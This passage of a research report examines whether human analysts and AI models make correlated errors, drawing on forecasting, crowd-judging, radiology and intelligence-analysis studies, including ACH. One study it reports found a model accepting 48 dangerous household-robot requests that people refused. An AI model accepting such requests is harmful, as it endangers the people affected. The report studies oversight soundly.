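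The same overlap can affect which evidence people see. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer had ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have received no interview. When the employers used 20 models from five companies, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is error. But if agencies ranked incoming reports with such models, the report about field hospitals could rank near the bottom of every queue. Researchers use the term "monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that fail in similar ways.

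### People and models as forecasters

Byun and Wilder compared the errors of people and models on two sets of forecasts. In the first, expert forecasters and GPT-5 answered 181 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about prediction markets and data series such as prices. In the second, GPT-5-mini predicted the size of effects that people had already tried to predict in 43 social-science survey experiments.

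Human and model errors were positively correlated, at 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments. Byun and Wilder then tried to reduce the correlation by changing the model's instructions.

| Instruction to the model | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Give a forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Estimate the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Give an unreasonable forecast, opposite to most people's | 0.498 | −0.338 |
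| Reason differently from your own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from a human forecaster | 0.985 | not tested |
| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | not tested |

There is reason to doubt the ForecastBench correlation. The experts' average squared error, where lower is better, was 0.514, but anyone who answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. The Metaculus crowd in Spiro's data scored 0.084. Even the model that was supposed to be unreasonable did far better than the experts, scoring 0.216. Perhaps the outcomes surprised nearly everyone, or perhaps someone matched forecasts to the wrong outcomes.

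Forecasts this poor produce highly correlated errors almost automatically. In the earlier example, the errors of two skilled forecasters with independent noise correlated at 0.69. If their forecasts instead averaged 0.7 for events that don't happen and 0.3 for those that do, each would have a squared error of 0.53 and the correlation would rise to 0.92. The correlation of 0.963 is therefore weak evidence that the experts and GPT-5 had much in common beyond being wrong about the same events.

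The result from the survey experiments is more believable, because the forecasts are of quantities and the errors are of a plausible size. But it is imprecise, with a margin of error that would run from about −0.09 to 0.48 if each experiment supplied one effect. Errors in the measured effects may also explain some of the correlation.

Byun and Wilder tried 12 combinations of prompt and task, and only one, the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments, turned a positive correlation negative. It raised the model's squared error by 23 per cent but made the model slightly more useful. Combining the model's forecasts with the human ones reduced the squared error of the adjusted human forecasts by about 6 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the plain prompt. This agrees with the theory that a less accurate adviser can help a person more if its errors tend to be in the opposite direction to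 theirs.

An agency would find it hard to use such a prompt in a red team, because the prompt told the model to move away from the usual forecast with or without a reason. A reader could use the resulting number in a formula but could not learn from it what the analysts had overlooked. Asking for different reasoning is closer to what a red team wants, but in the survey experiments it left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.213. Fresh arguments from an assistant may therefore lead to much the same conclusion as the original draft. A red team could check this by asking for a probability along with the arguments.

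Byun and Wilder also tested whether a rule for combining human and model forecasts works on a new topic, by fitting it on all the other topics. For ForecastBench questions about violent events, the squared error was 0.121, only slightly worse than the 0.111 from a rule fitted on that topic. But for survey experiments about the credibility of sexual misconduct claims, the error rose by more than the average error of the adjusted human forecasts. An agency that measured error correlation on elections would have to measure it again before relying on it for coups.

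### People and models as judges of AI behaviour

The clearest comparison of people with models comes from Shi and colleagues, who collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI system's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a request, and which statements about a culture were true. Three crowd workers answered each question without AI help, and the researchers took their most common answer. They did the same with five attempts each by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

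On the 3,163 questions that the researchers had set aside for testing, the people got 64.6 per cent right, Gemini 64.9 per cent and Sonnet 67.0 per cent. Because these scores are close, a difference in how much their errors overlap can't be explained by a large difference in skill.

| Pair | Error correlation (φ) | Questions at least one got right |
|---|---|---|
| People and Sonnet | 0.41 | 79.1% |
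| People and Gemini | 0.41 | 78.1% |
| Sonnet and Gemini | 0.60 | 74.9% |

The people correctly answered about 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and Gemini about 24%. A judge as accurate as either but with fully independent errors would have answered about 65% correctly. The people's score was more than half of that, and Gemini's was little more than a third. The people did better than Gemini on Sonnet's errors in seven of the eight groups of questions.

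Some of these corrections involved the practical judgement one would hope for from a human reviewer. On a set of household tasks with clearly specified actions, the people refused 48 dangerous requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that the people accepted. In a set of reports by a simulated share trader, Sonnet called 31 honest messages deceptive when the people had judged them correctly. The people made the opposite mistake on two.

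Other corrections were less impressive, because a short program that counted Sonnet's answers could have flagged most of the cases where the people were useful. The questions about culture allowed several true statements, but nearly all had exactly one. In the cases where only one side was right, the people were right in 96 and Sonnet in 23 when Sonnet had marked more than one statement as true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, it was right in 133 and the people in 20.

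Shi and colleagues also chose the questions in a way that favoured people, keeping a task only if a screening model got less than 70 per cent right. They rejected one task on which the model scored 96 per cent, which left at most 4 per cent of the answers to correct. The crowd workers may also have looked things up online, since the instructions for most tasks did not clearly forbid it. That could have made their errors less like the models', although the models could also search on the factual and cultural questions.

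Reaching 79.1 per cent would require always knowing whether to believe the people or Sonnet. Shi and colleagues tried to automate that choice. One rule was to use whichever answers were more consistent, those of the three people or those from the model's five attempts. It reached about 68 per cent, a gain of one percentage point out of a possible twelve. Across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and human groups, including people who had AI help, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

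An intelligence agency could treat disagreement between people and models as a reason to look for more evidence, rather than choosing an answer mechanically. The lower correlation between their errors would then be an advantage. But on about 21 per cent of the test questions, the people and Sonnet were both wrong, and whenever one of those questions had only two possible answers, they gave the same wrong answer.

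### Whether models copy human bias

If models learned their mistakes from human writing, their errors should resemble those people already made. Spiro looked for this resemblance by comparing average bias in five subject areas. Bias is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, so a positive figure means forecasters expected too many events. The table separates human forecasts on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from those on questions that resolved later.

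| Subject | Questions before / after | Models | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 points | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

Before ChatGPT, the correlation between the models' biases and people's was 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. If Spiro is right, a model that appears neutral may repeat the prejudice of the analyst who consults it.

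The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The correlation is based on only five subjects and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Much of it depends on technology, which had only 16 questions in the earlier period. Without technology, the correlation falls to about 0.55, which could easily be chance with only four subjects left.

The match between people and models before ChatGPT may also reflect shared outcomes, because most of the questions behind the models' averages are ones that people answered in that period. If several expected technologies failed to arrive on time, both the people and the models would appear biased towards technology, even if they had made their forecasts in different ways. The later human forecasts concern different questions with different outcomes, which may be why the match disappears. The correlation for the later period is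 −0.28, but a different outcome on a single technology question would have moved the human average by 12.5 points. In Spiro's own test, the change between the periods was well within the range expected by chance.

Still, models have probably learned some of the biases in human writing, and research on images suggests the same. Goel and colleagues report that in 2021 Geirhos and colleagues found an early trend of image-recognition models making mistakes more like people's when trained on more data. In Spiro's data, people and models overestimated geopolitical events by almost the same amount before ChatGPT. Geopolitics had the most questions in that data and is the subject closest to intelligence work.

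The evidence that people make different mistakes from models is stronger, because Shi and colleagues had thousands of questions and compared people directly with a second model. Byun and Wilder also note that an earlier analysis of the survey experiments found that the human and model forecasts each contained useful information the other lacked. These findings are compatible with inherited bias, since people and models still share many more errors than chance would produce.

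How long this will last depends on accuracy as well as correlation. Suppose a model improves until it is wrong on only 50 questions in 1,000, while a reviewer is still wrong on 200. If φ stays at 0.41, the reviewer will be right on only about 4 of the model's 50 errors. She will also be wrong on about 154 questions that the model got right, so most of her objections will be mistaken. If their errors were independent, she would be right on 40 of the 50. As models improve, a human reviewer will therefore remain useful only if her errors are much less correlated with theirs, which probably means having evidence that the models lack.

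### How far public questions resemble classified work

Some Metaculus questions about geopolitics and ForecastBench's questions about violent events are similar to those an intelligence agency might ask. Most of the other material is less like intelligence work. For example, deciding whether a robot should obey a request, as a crowd worker does, is quite different from weighing an informant's report, as an analyst does, although both require judging intentions from incomplete evidence.

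These tests differ from intelligence work most in access to information. The people and models tested worked mainly from public knowledge. An analyst who has an intercepted message that is unavailable to the model should share fewer errors with the model than the tests suggest. Public tests can't show how many fewer in a particular agency, because that depends on what its model can search.

Most of the tests also supply the possible answers, so they don't detect mistakes like the one in the border case, where the assistant left out the field hospitals. A multiple-choice test records a wrong choice between exercise and invasion, but not that two judges overlooked the same report. To measure shared omissions, researchers could give people and models a file of mixed reports, ask each to list the important ones, and count how often both miss an item that experts marked in advance.

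The people in the tests also differ from intelligence analysts. Analysts know more about their subjects than crowd workers do, so they should catch more of a model's factual mistakes. But they have also read the specialist literature that the model learned from, so crowd workers, though less accurate, could be more independent of the model. An agency could test whether its experts make the best reviewers by giving them and capable people from outside the subject some of the same questions, then comparing how many of the model's errors each group catches.

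Finally, the three models in Spiro's test are now old, and the makers of the models that Shi and colleagues and Byun and Wilder tested have since released newer ones. The newer models are probably more accurate, and if the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found has continued, their remaining mistakes will be more alike. An agency that relies on an older measurement may therefore overestimate how much a second supplier adds.

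## Experiments on people who see AI advice

The tests that compared people with models did not show people the models' answers. An analyst with an AI assistant will often see its answer before settling on her own, and so may a red team. Experiments that give people AI advice help show whether the advice makes their mistakes more alike.

Advice can affect people in at least three ways. Suppose troop movements like those in the border case end in invasion 10 per cent of the time. After reading the week's reports, the assistant puts the probability at 40 per cent. An analyst who would have said 15 per cent is deferring if she reports 40 instead. She is anchoring if she starts from the assistant's figure and adjusts too little, stopping at 30. She is counting shared evidence twice if she has already reached 40 per cent from the same reports and treats the assistant's figure as new evidence. The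 reports multiplied the odds of invasion by six, from 1:9 to 6:9, and if she multiplies them by six again, she will wrongly arrive at 80 per cent.

Deferring to the assistant or anchoring on its answer brings an analyst's judgment closer to the assistant's, and so to those of everyone else who consults it. Double counting the evidence she shares with the assistant can push her judgment beyond the assistant's, and she may end up further from a colleague who noticed the overlap. A list of the assistant's sources might correct double counting, but it would do little for an analyst who has stopped forming her own view.

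### Deferring to advice about aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft that were partly or wholly obscured, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI system then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their own answers. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training.

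According to the study's 2023 preprint, participants switched 23 per cent of the time. This understates how far they deferred, because they had no reason to switch when the advice matched their first answer. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted the first answer half the time, so participants probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. If two participants had received the same advice and each had followed it that often, the correlation (φ) between their errors would have been about 0.2 (0.46²), even if their errors were otherwise independent.

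It is less clear that they were wrong to defer. During practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing, and they could not have known that the advice was equally poor. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to a well-trained adviser, and people who did better in practice switched less. Participants also deferred to human advisers. They switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI system when the adviser was extensively trained, and more often for the AI only when the adviser was still in training.

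Horowitz and Kahn expected a little knowledge of AI to be the most dangerous amount. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This is only weak evidence that training analysts in AI would make them harder to mislead, because the researchers did not assign experience at random. About three quarters of the participants also scored below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the estimate for the most experienced people depends on relatively few of them.

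The AI adviser in this experiment gave a recommendation without explaining it. A current assistant would explain why it classified the aircraft as hostile, which might make people defer to it more or help them notice a mistake.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The clearest evidence of correlation neglect comes from an experiment without AI advice. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three messages, which gave the average of A's and B's estimates, of A's and C's, and of A's and D's.

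In one task the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could use A's estimate, 12, to work out the other three. The best guess was the average of the original estimates, 7.75. Averaging the messages gives 9.88, because all four include A's estimate. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

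The true number happened to be 10, so the people who double-counted were closer. They were further off when the true number was 10,000 and A's estimate was only 2,543. The median guess was then 7,232 in the group that saw the original estimates and 6,200 in the group that saw the overlapping messages. Averaging the messages gives A 62.5 per cent of the weight instead of 25 per cent, which makes the variance of the error 75 per cent larger. Four independent estimates combined this way are only about as accurate as 2.3 weighted equally.

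The two groups' guesses differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, even though the participants knew exactly how the messages overlapped, had to pass a test on this before starting, and had five minutes for each guess. The double counting cost them about €2.70 each, nearly half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments, people spent longer on the tasks but double-counted just as much.

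The median participant with overlapping messages scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 (allowing for the overlap completely) to 1 (ignoring it). Enke and Zimmermann also fitted a statistical model that sorted 94 participants into two types, with 83 per cent mostly ignoring the overlap and 17 per cent almost entirely correcting for it. The 83 per cent figure may be too high for people in general, because answers in that group varied widely and the median score in two other versions of the experiment was only 0.24 and 0.39. Amin and colleagues' model, in which advice can make a fairly good analyst worse, assumes a score of 1.

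Several changes reduced the neglect. It disappeared when there were only two computers and one message that averaged their estimates, although people in that version could get the right answer by copying the message. It returned when the researchers kept two computers but sent three messages based on them. It nearly disappeared, with a median score of 0.02, when the same people received overlapping messages in some tasks and separate estimates in others, and had to pay attention to which was which. A written hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did had about the same effect. Most people could evidently do the arithmetic but did not notice that they needed to.

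This is encouraging for an agency, because a reminder is easy to give. But Enke and Zimmermann caution that pointing out an overlap in one context may not help people in another. An analyst also faces a harder problem than the students, who knew that A's estimate was in every message. She may not know which of the reports on her desk influenced the assistant's answer.

In eight of the ten tasks, guesses varied significantly more among people with overlapping messages, because some corrected for the overlap and others did not. Double counting did not make the guesses more alike, so a manager who looked only for converging opinions would have missed it.

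Enke and Zimmermann found signs of the same neglect with real newspaper articles about economic forecasts. A German research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own, so people who read both were partly reading the institute's opinion twice. This resembles the circular reporting that made Curveball's claims look well supported.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

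Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's probability that each condition was present, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The judgments of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answers.

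The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3 per cent, but on average they came no closer to the specialists' standard. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt performance when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but hurt the performance of those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a condition out.

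To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared three mathematical models of how the radiologists revised their opinions. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved and wrongly treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

A radiologist who treats an AI's prediction as independent of her own assessment can revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition, she puts this patient's chance at 50 per cent, and the AI's prediction is 30 per cent. Taken alone, the prediction looks like evidence for the condition because it is three times the usual rate. If she combines it with her own view using the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she will go up to about 59 per cent. But the AI's prediction is based on the same image and is lower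 than her estimate, which would normally be a reason to go down.

The researchers calculated that the correct adjustment and the one that ignored the overlap pointed in opposite directions in 22.5 per cent of assessments. In those, seeing the AI's prediction increased the radiologists' average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1 per cent, the radiologists adjusted in the right direction without going too far, and their error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, where they risked overshooting, it rose by 3.2 points, so the average error across all assessments barely changed.

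The evidence for how the radiologists behaved is stronger than the evidence for why. Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and none of the three models allowed for radiologists simply moving part of the way towards the AI's figure. In the example, that habit might take the radiologist down to 46 per cent instead of up to 59, but in many other cases the two explanations predict similar answers. The specialists' standard also can't reveal mistakes that the specialists shared with the radiologists or the AI.

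In one part of the experiment, 35 radiologists recorded a judgement on each case before they saw the AI's prediction. The researchers found no evidence that the order in which radiologists worked with and without the AI affected the quality of their diagnoses. Recording a judgement first, a common remedy for anchoring, may therefore not be enough to prevent double counting.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to give a case either to the AI alone or to an unassisted radiologist than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They leave open whether this applies to generative AI. Their system was an image classifier from 2019, which gave a probability without reasons.

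### Forecasters with AI assistants

Advice that improves each person's judgement can make a group's combined judgement worse. Suppose ten forecasters make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, and consult a tool whose error also has a variance of 1 and is independent of theirs. Each forecaster moves a fraction w of the way from her own estimate to the tool's. The variance of her error becomes (1 − w)² + w², and the variance of the error in the group's average estimate becomes (1 − w)²/10 + w².

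| Distance moved towards the tool | Error variance, one forecaster | Error variance, average of ten | Correlation between two forecasters' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| All the way | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A modest move towards the tool's estimate makes each forecaster much more accurate and barely harms the accuracy of the group's average. When forecasters move 50 per cent of the way, each is as accurate as she can be with this tool, but the average of the ten has nearly three times the error variance it had without the tool. The radiologists' shift of about 18 per cent would be near the harmless end of this range if it were uniform, but they may have moved much further on some cases than on others.

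In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. In November 2023 they asked people recruited online to forecast six numbers, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. The analysis covered 991 participants. Some could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts, so the experiment had no group without AI.

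People with the expert assistant had an average error 24 per cent lower than the control group, and people with the deliberately flawed assistant had an average error 28 per cent lower. The difference between the two assistants was not significant, and it depended heavily on one question about the computing power behind Bitcoin. Without that question, the expert assistant reduced error by 41 per cent and the flawed one by 29 per cent.

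When asked directly how many commercial flights would be in operation on 31 December, the flawed assistant gave an answer that was 46 per cent too high. Yet the people who could consult it had less than a tenth of the control group's average error on that question. Many participants probably had no idea of the right order of magnitude, so even an answer this far off was much better than their own guess. An analyst who has followed a country for years is less likely to make wild guesses about it, so she would gain less from a poor anchor and could become less accurate by relying on it.

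Schoenegger and colleagues had predicted that the assistants would reduce the variety of forecasts and so make the crowd's combined forecast less accurate. They report that their data did not consistently support this. The result is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because six questions give only six combined forecasts per group to compare.

The spread of forecasts may have narrowed. On all six questions, the size of people's errors varied less in both assisted groups than in the control group. Much of this could come from fewer wild guesses, which would make a crowd more accurate. The narrowing would be harmful if people who had good but different reasons for their forecasts gave them up for the assistant's. The size of the errors is not enough to distinguish these two causes.

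The best models are now much stronger than GPT-4-Turbo, which was new in November 2023, and this changes the calculation. If the tool's error variance were a quarter of each forecaster's, ten people who moved halfway towards it would have a combined error variance of about 0.09, slightly better than the 0.10 they would have without it. A good enough tool can therefore improve a group's average even while making its members' mistakes more alike. This is less helpful for a red team, because its job is to catch the mistakes that remain, and the correlation between two people's errors in this example would still rise from 0 to 0.2.

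### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

In an observational study, Spiro looked for signs that forecasters had begun to follow AI models of their own accord after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. On Metaculus, 179 questions were open both before and after that date. For each, Spiro took the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 and the first after 1 February 2023, and checked whether the community had moved towards the forecasts of the three models whose errors Spiro had compared.

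It had, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasters and models could both have been moving towards the truth as news came in, so Spiro estimated the two influences together:

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (model forecast − earlier forecast)

The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, meaning that once the outcome was taken into account, the community had moved 2.3 per cent of the way towards the models. A move of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are compatible both with no influence and with a move of 7 per cent of the way in three months.

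The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. By the usual calculation, the reported standard error of 0.025 implies that raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 1,300 questions. Spiro suggests that about 500 would be enough for a proper test, but by the same calculation 500 would raise the chance to only about 46 per cent.

More questions would not solve every problem. Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, and nobody could have consulted those models in February 2023. Forecasters who copied the original ChatGPT would show up in the results only if its answers were similar to those of the later models. Many forecasters may not yet have tried ChatGPT two months after its launch. The community forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so a minority who copied a model's answers might hardly have moved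 it. People on Metaculus were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

Spiro also found no change in the variance of the community's forecasts. That variance measures how much the combined forecast differed from one question to another, so it would not show whether people answering the same question had come to agree more, which is what matters for the independence of a second opinion.

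The study is therefore weak evidence that AI had little influence on one group of skilled forecasters in the first months of ChatGPT. It provides almost no evidence about analysts whose agency has built an AI assistant into the software they use every day.

### From short tasks to months on one account

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend their choice by arguing that fairly junior military staff identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect the public to approach the task differently. That argument is reasonable for identifying aircraft, but not for judging a foreign leader's intentions, for which analysts spend years learning a language and a political system.

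The experiment with radiologists is the best evidence on whether expertise helps people use AI advice, and the radiologists did not use the AI well despite their training. Analysts might be better at spotting overlap because tracing claims to their sources is part of their work, but their record in the Iraq case is a reason not to count on it.

The tasks were also short. Participants had a few seconds for an aircraft and five minutes for a container, whereas an analyst may work on the same country with the same assistant for months. She might learn where it tends to be wrong and defer to it less. She might also forget which of her opinions came from it, and then treat its next answer as support for a view she thinks is her own. When Enke and Zimmermann had people trade assets using overlapping messages, the traders learned the true value and their profit or loss after every round, but their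 double counting hardly decreased. Intelligence analysts get slower and less certain feedback than those traders did.

In all these experiments, participants gave a number or chose between fixed answers, but a red team's main product is an argument. Two teams could give different probabilities and still raise the same objections, because the same assistant suggested them. Suppose ten red teams working alone each find five weaknesses in a judgement, for a total of 30 different ones. With an assistant, each team might find eight, but with so much overlap that the ten lists together contained only 12. Every team chief would see an improvement, but the agency would have 18 fewer objections, and the one about the field hospitals might be among those missing.

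## Trials of structured techniques and assigned dissent

Intelligence agencies relied on structured techniques and devil's advocates to catch errors long before they had AI assistants. Researchers have mostly tested whether these methods make analysts more accurate, but some results are also relevant to error correlation.

### How ACH works, and how one source can count twice

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an explanation one already prefers. The analyst rates each piece of evidence against each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). She then adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ranks first the one whose total is closest to zero.

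In the border case, suppose the analyst has five items of evidence and considers three hypotheses: an exercise, an invasion, and a threat meant to win concessions. The table shows 0 where an item fits the hypothesis or has no bearing on it.

| Evidence | Exercise | Invasion | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troop trains reach the border | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Army sets up field hospitals without publicity | −2 | 0 | −2 |
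| Government has announced no exercise | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency's own report: troops go home on the 20th | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Allied service's report: troops go home on the 20th | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| **Total** | **−3** | **−4** | **−4** |
| **Total if the last two reports count once** | **−3** | **−2** | **−3** |

The hospitals are evidence against a threat as well as against an exercise, because a government that wanted to frighten its neighbour would have let the neighbour see them.

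With all five rows counted, the exercise hypothesis ranks first. But suppose both services got the date of the 20th from the same army officer. Their reports are then one piece of evidence, and counting it once puts invasion first. The officer may only have been repeating a cover story, but counting his claim twice gives it enough weight to offset the evidence of the field hospitals.

The instructions for ACH don't explain how to treat evidence that isn't independent. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) found ACH ineffective at handling correlated evidence. Users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if each were a separate source. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reported that users did this even more when the researchers made the redundancy more obvious. Karvetski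 and Mandel suggest that people filling in a matrix copy a repeated pattern from one row to the next. In contrast, a written hint led Enke and Zimmermann's students to nearly stop double-counting.

A later step in ACH could expose the problem. The analyst is supposed to check how much the conclusion depends on a few critical items. Deleting either report about the 20th would change the ranking, which would at least give her a reason to ask where the reports came from.

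ACH also ignores how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand, an objection the National Academies have listed. In the border case, the table omits the fact that the last three deployments were exercises. Leaving this out protects analysts who would make too much of precedent, but it misleads those who would have weighed it properly.

### What happened when analysts used it

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were randomly assigned to use ACH after a half-day of training. The others could work however they liked and were trained afterwards. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience.

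Everyone had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the region's population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent). They also knew how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these features the man had. If the features are treated as independent, the correct answer was a 46 per cent chance that he came from the Conda, the second-largest tribe, and chances of 31, 15 and 8 per cent for the other tribes.

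| | ACH users | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Listed all 12 items of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |

ACH did not noticeably help analysts choose the right tribe. But the experiment had so few participants that the margin of error on this comparison is about 27 percentage points either way, so ACH could still help or harm substantially. The ACH users' probability estimates were less accurate by 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference that could also be due to chance (p = 0.14).

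Both groups did badly. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25 per cent would have had an average error of only 13.5 points.

Much of the error came from probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent. If an analyst gives the tribes 30, 40, 60 and 50 per cent, the total is 180, and dividing each figure by 1.8 turns them into 17, 22, 33 and 28. This correction reduced the average error for all 50 analysts from 23 points to 13. Another method, which makes the smallest changes that bring the total to 100, reduced it to 15. When the researchers then averaged the 50 sets of figures corrected by the second method, the error fell to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original 23. Groups of three were enough to get most of the gain from averaging.

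Part of that gain came from averaging itself, which pulls every figure towards 25 per cent. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. But the analysts' averages also ranked the tribes more accurately as the groups grew, and averages of random answers did not, so pooling did bring out some of what the analysts knew.

A supporter of ACH could object that the experiment hardly tested it, since only 5 of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, and only one applied the rating scale consistently. Most added up evidence on both sides, which is arguably more sensible. Dhami and colleagues reply that they examined ACH as trained analysts use it. The training did teach ACH users to judge how useful each item was. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts, but they didn't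 use that knowledge to produce better probabilities.

The evidence in this task was also unrealistically tidy. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases about a criminal suspect, with informants of varying reliability and probabilities expressed in words such as "likely". The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's probability estimates were consistent with one another and with that person's own reading of the evidence. ACH users did no better than people with no technique. They also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it favoured one.

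ACH may target a bias that many analysts don't have. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets on problems designed to reveal which evidence they relied on. Two thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone. In a separate experiment with 161 people at a British university, 62 per cent of those who saw the evidence in an ACH-style table relied on supporting evidence alone. When the table listed hypotheses in rows instead of columns, this fell to 39 per cent. Dhami and colleagues also describe an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues in which 191 law students investigated a suspect. Students trained in ACH were no more open to evidence of innocence than students who had only read about cognitive bias, and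 only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

### Whether ACH makes errors more alike

The experiment with the tribes gives some indication of error correlation, though none of these researchers set out to measure it. Two analysts drawn at random from the ACH group would both have ignored the population shares 77 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for two analysts from the other group. ACH has no step for such information, so its users tended to make the same omission.

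That omission would have pushed them towards the same wrong answer. An analyst who weighed all 12 features perfectly but ignored the population shares would have given the smallest tribe, the Acanda, a chance of about 35 per cent, roughly level with the Conda, when its real chance was 8 per cent.

ACH made a different omission less common. Only 2 of the 25 analysts who used it failed to list all the evidence, compared with 8 of the 25 who didn't. Two ACH users would therefore both have had an incomplete list less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for two of the other analysts. ACH can reduce or increase shared omissions, depending on whether it includes the relevant step.

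Karvetski and colleagues had people judge probabilities before and after using ACH. Individually, ACH users were about as accurate as the control group. But averages of several people's judgements were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap widened as more people's judgements were averaged. This would be expected if ACH made people's errors more alike.

At least part of the result has a less worrying explanation. ACH also made people's probabilities less coherent, and if everyone overstates the probability of every hypothesis, averaging won't remove the excess. An agency can correct this shared error by adjusting each person's probabilities to total 100 per cent. Among the 50 British analysts, doing so removed nearly all the difference in accuracy between the two groups. A shared failure to consider how common each tribe was would be harder to correct afterwards.

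Using the same technique also doesn't remove the effects of starting with the same opinion. In a small experiment by Convertino and colleagues, which Dhami and colleagues summarise, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. All the groups showed some confirmation bias, but it was stronger in those whose members began with similar beliefs.

### The argument over structured techniques

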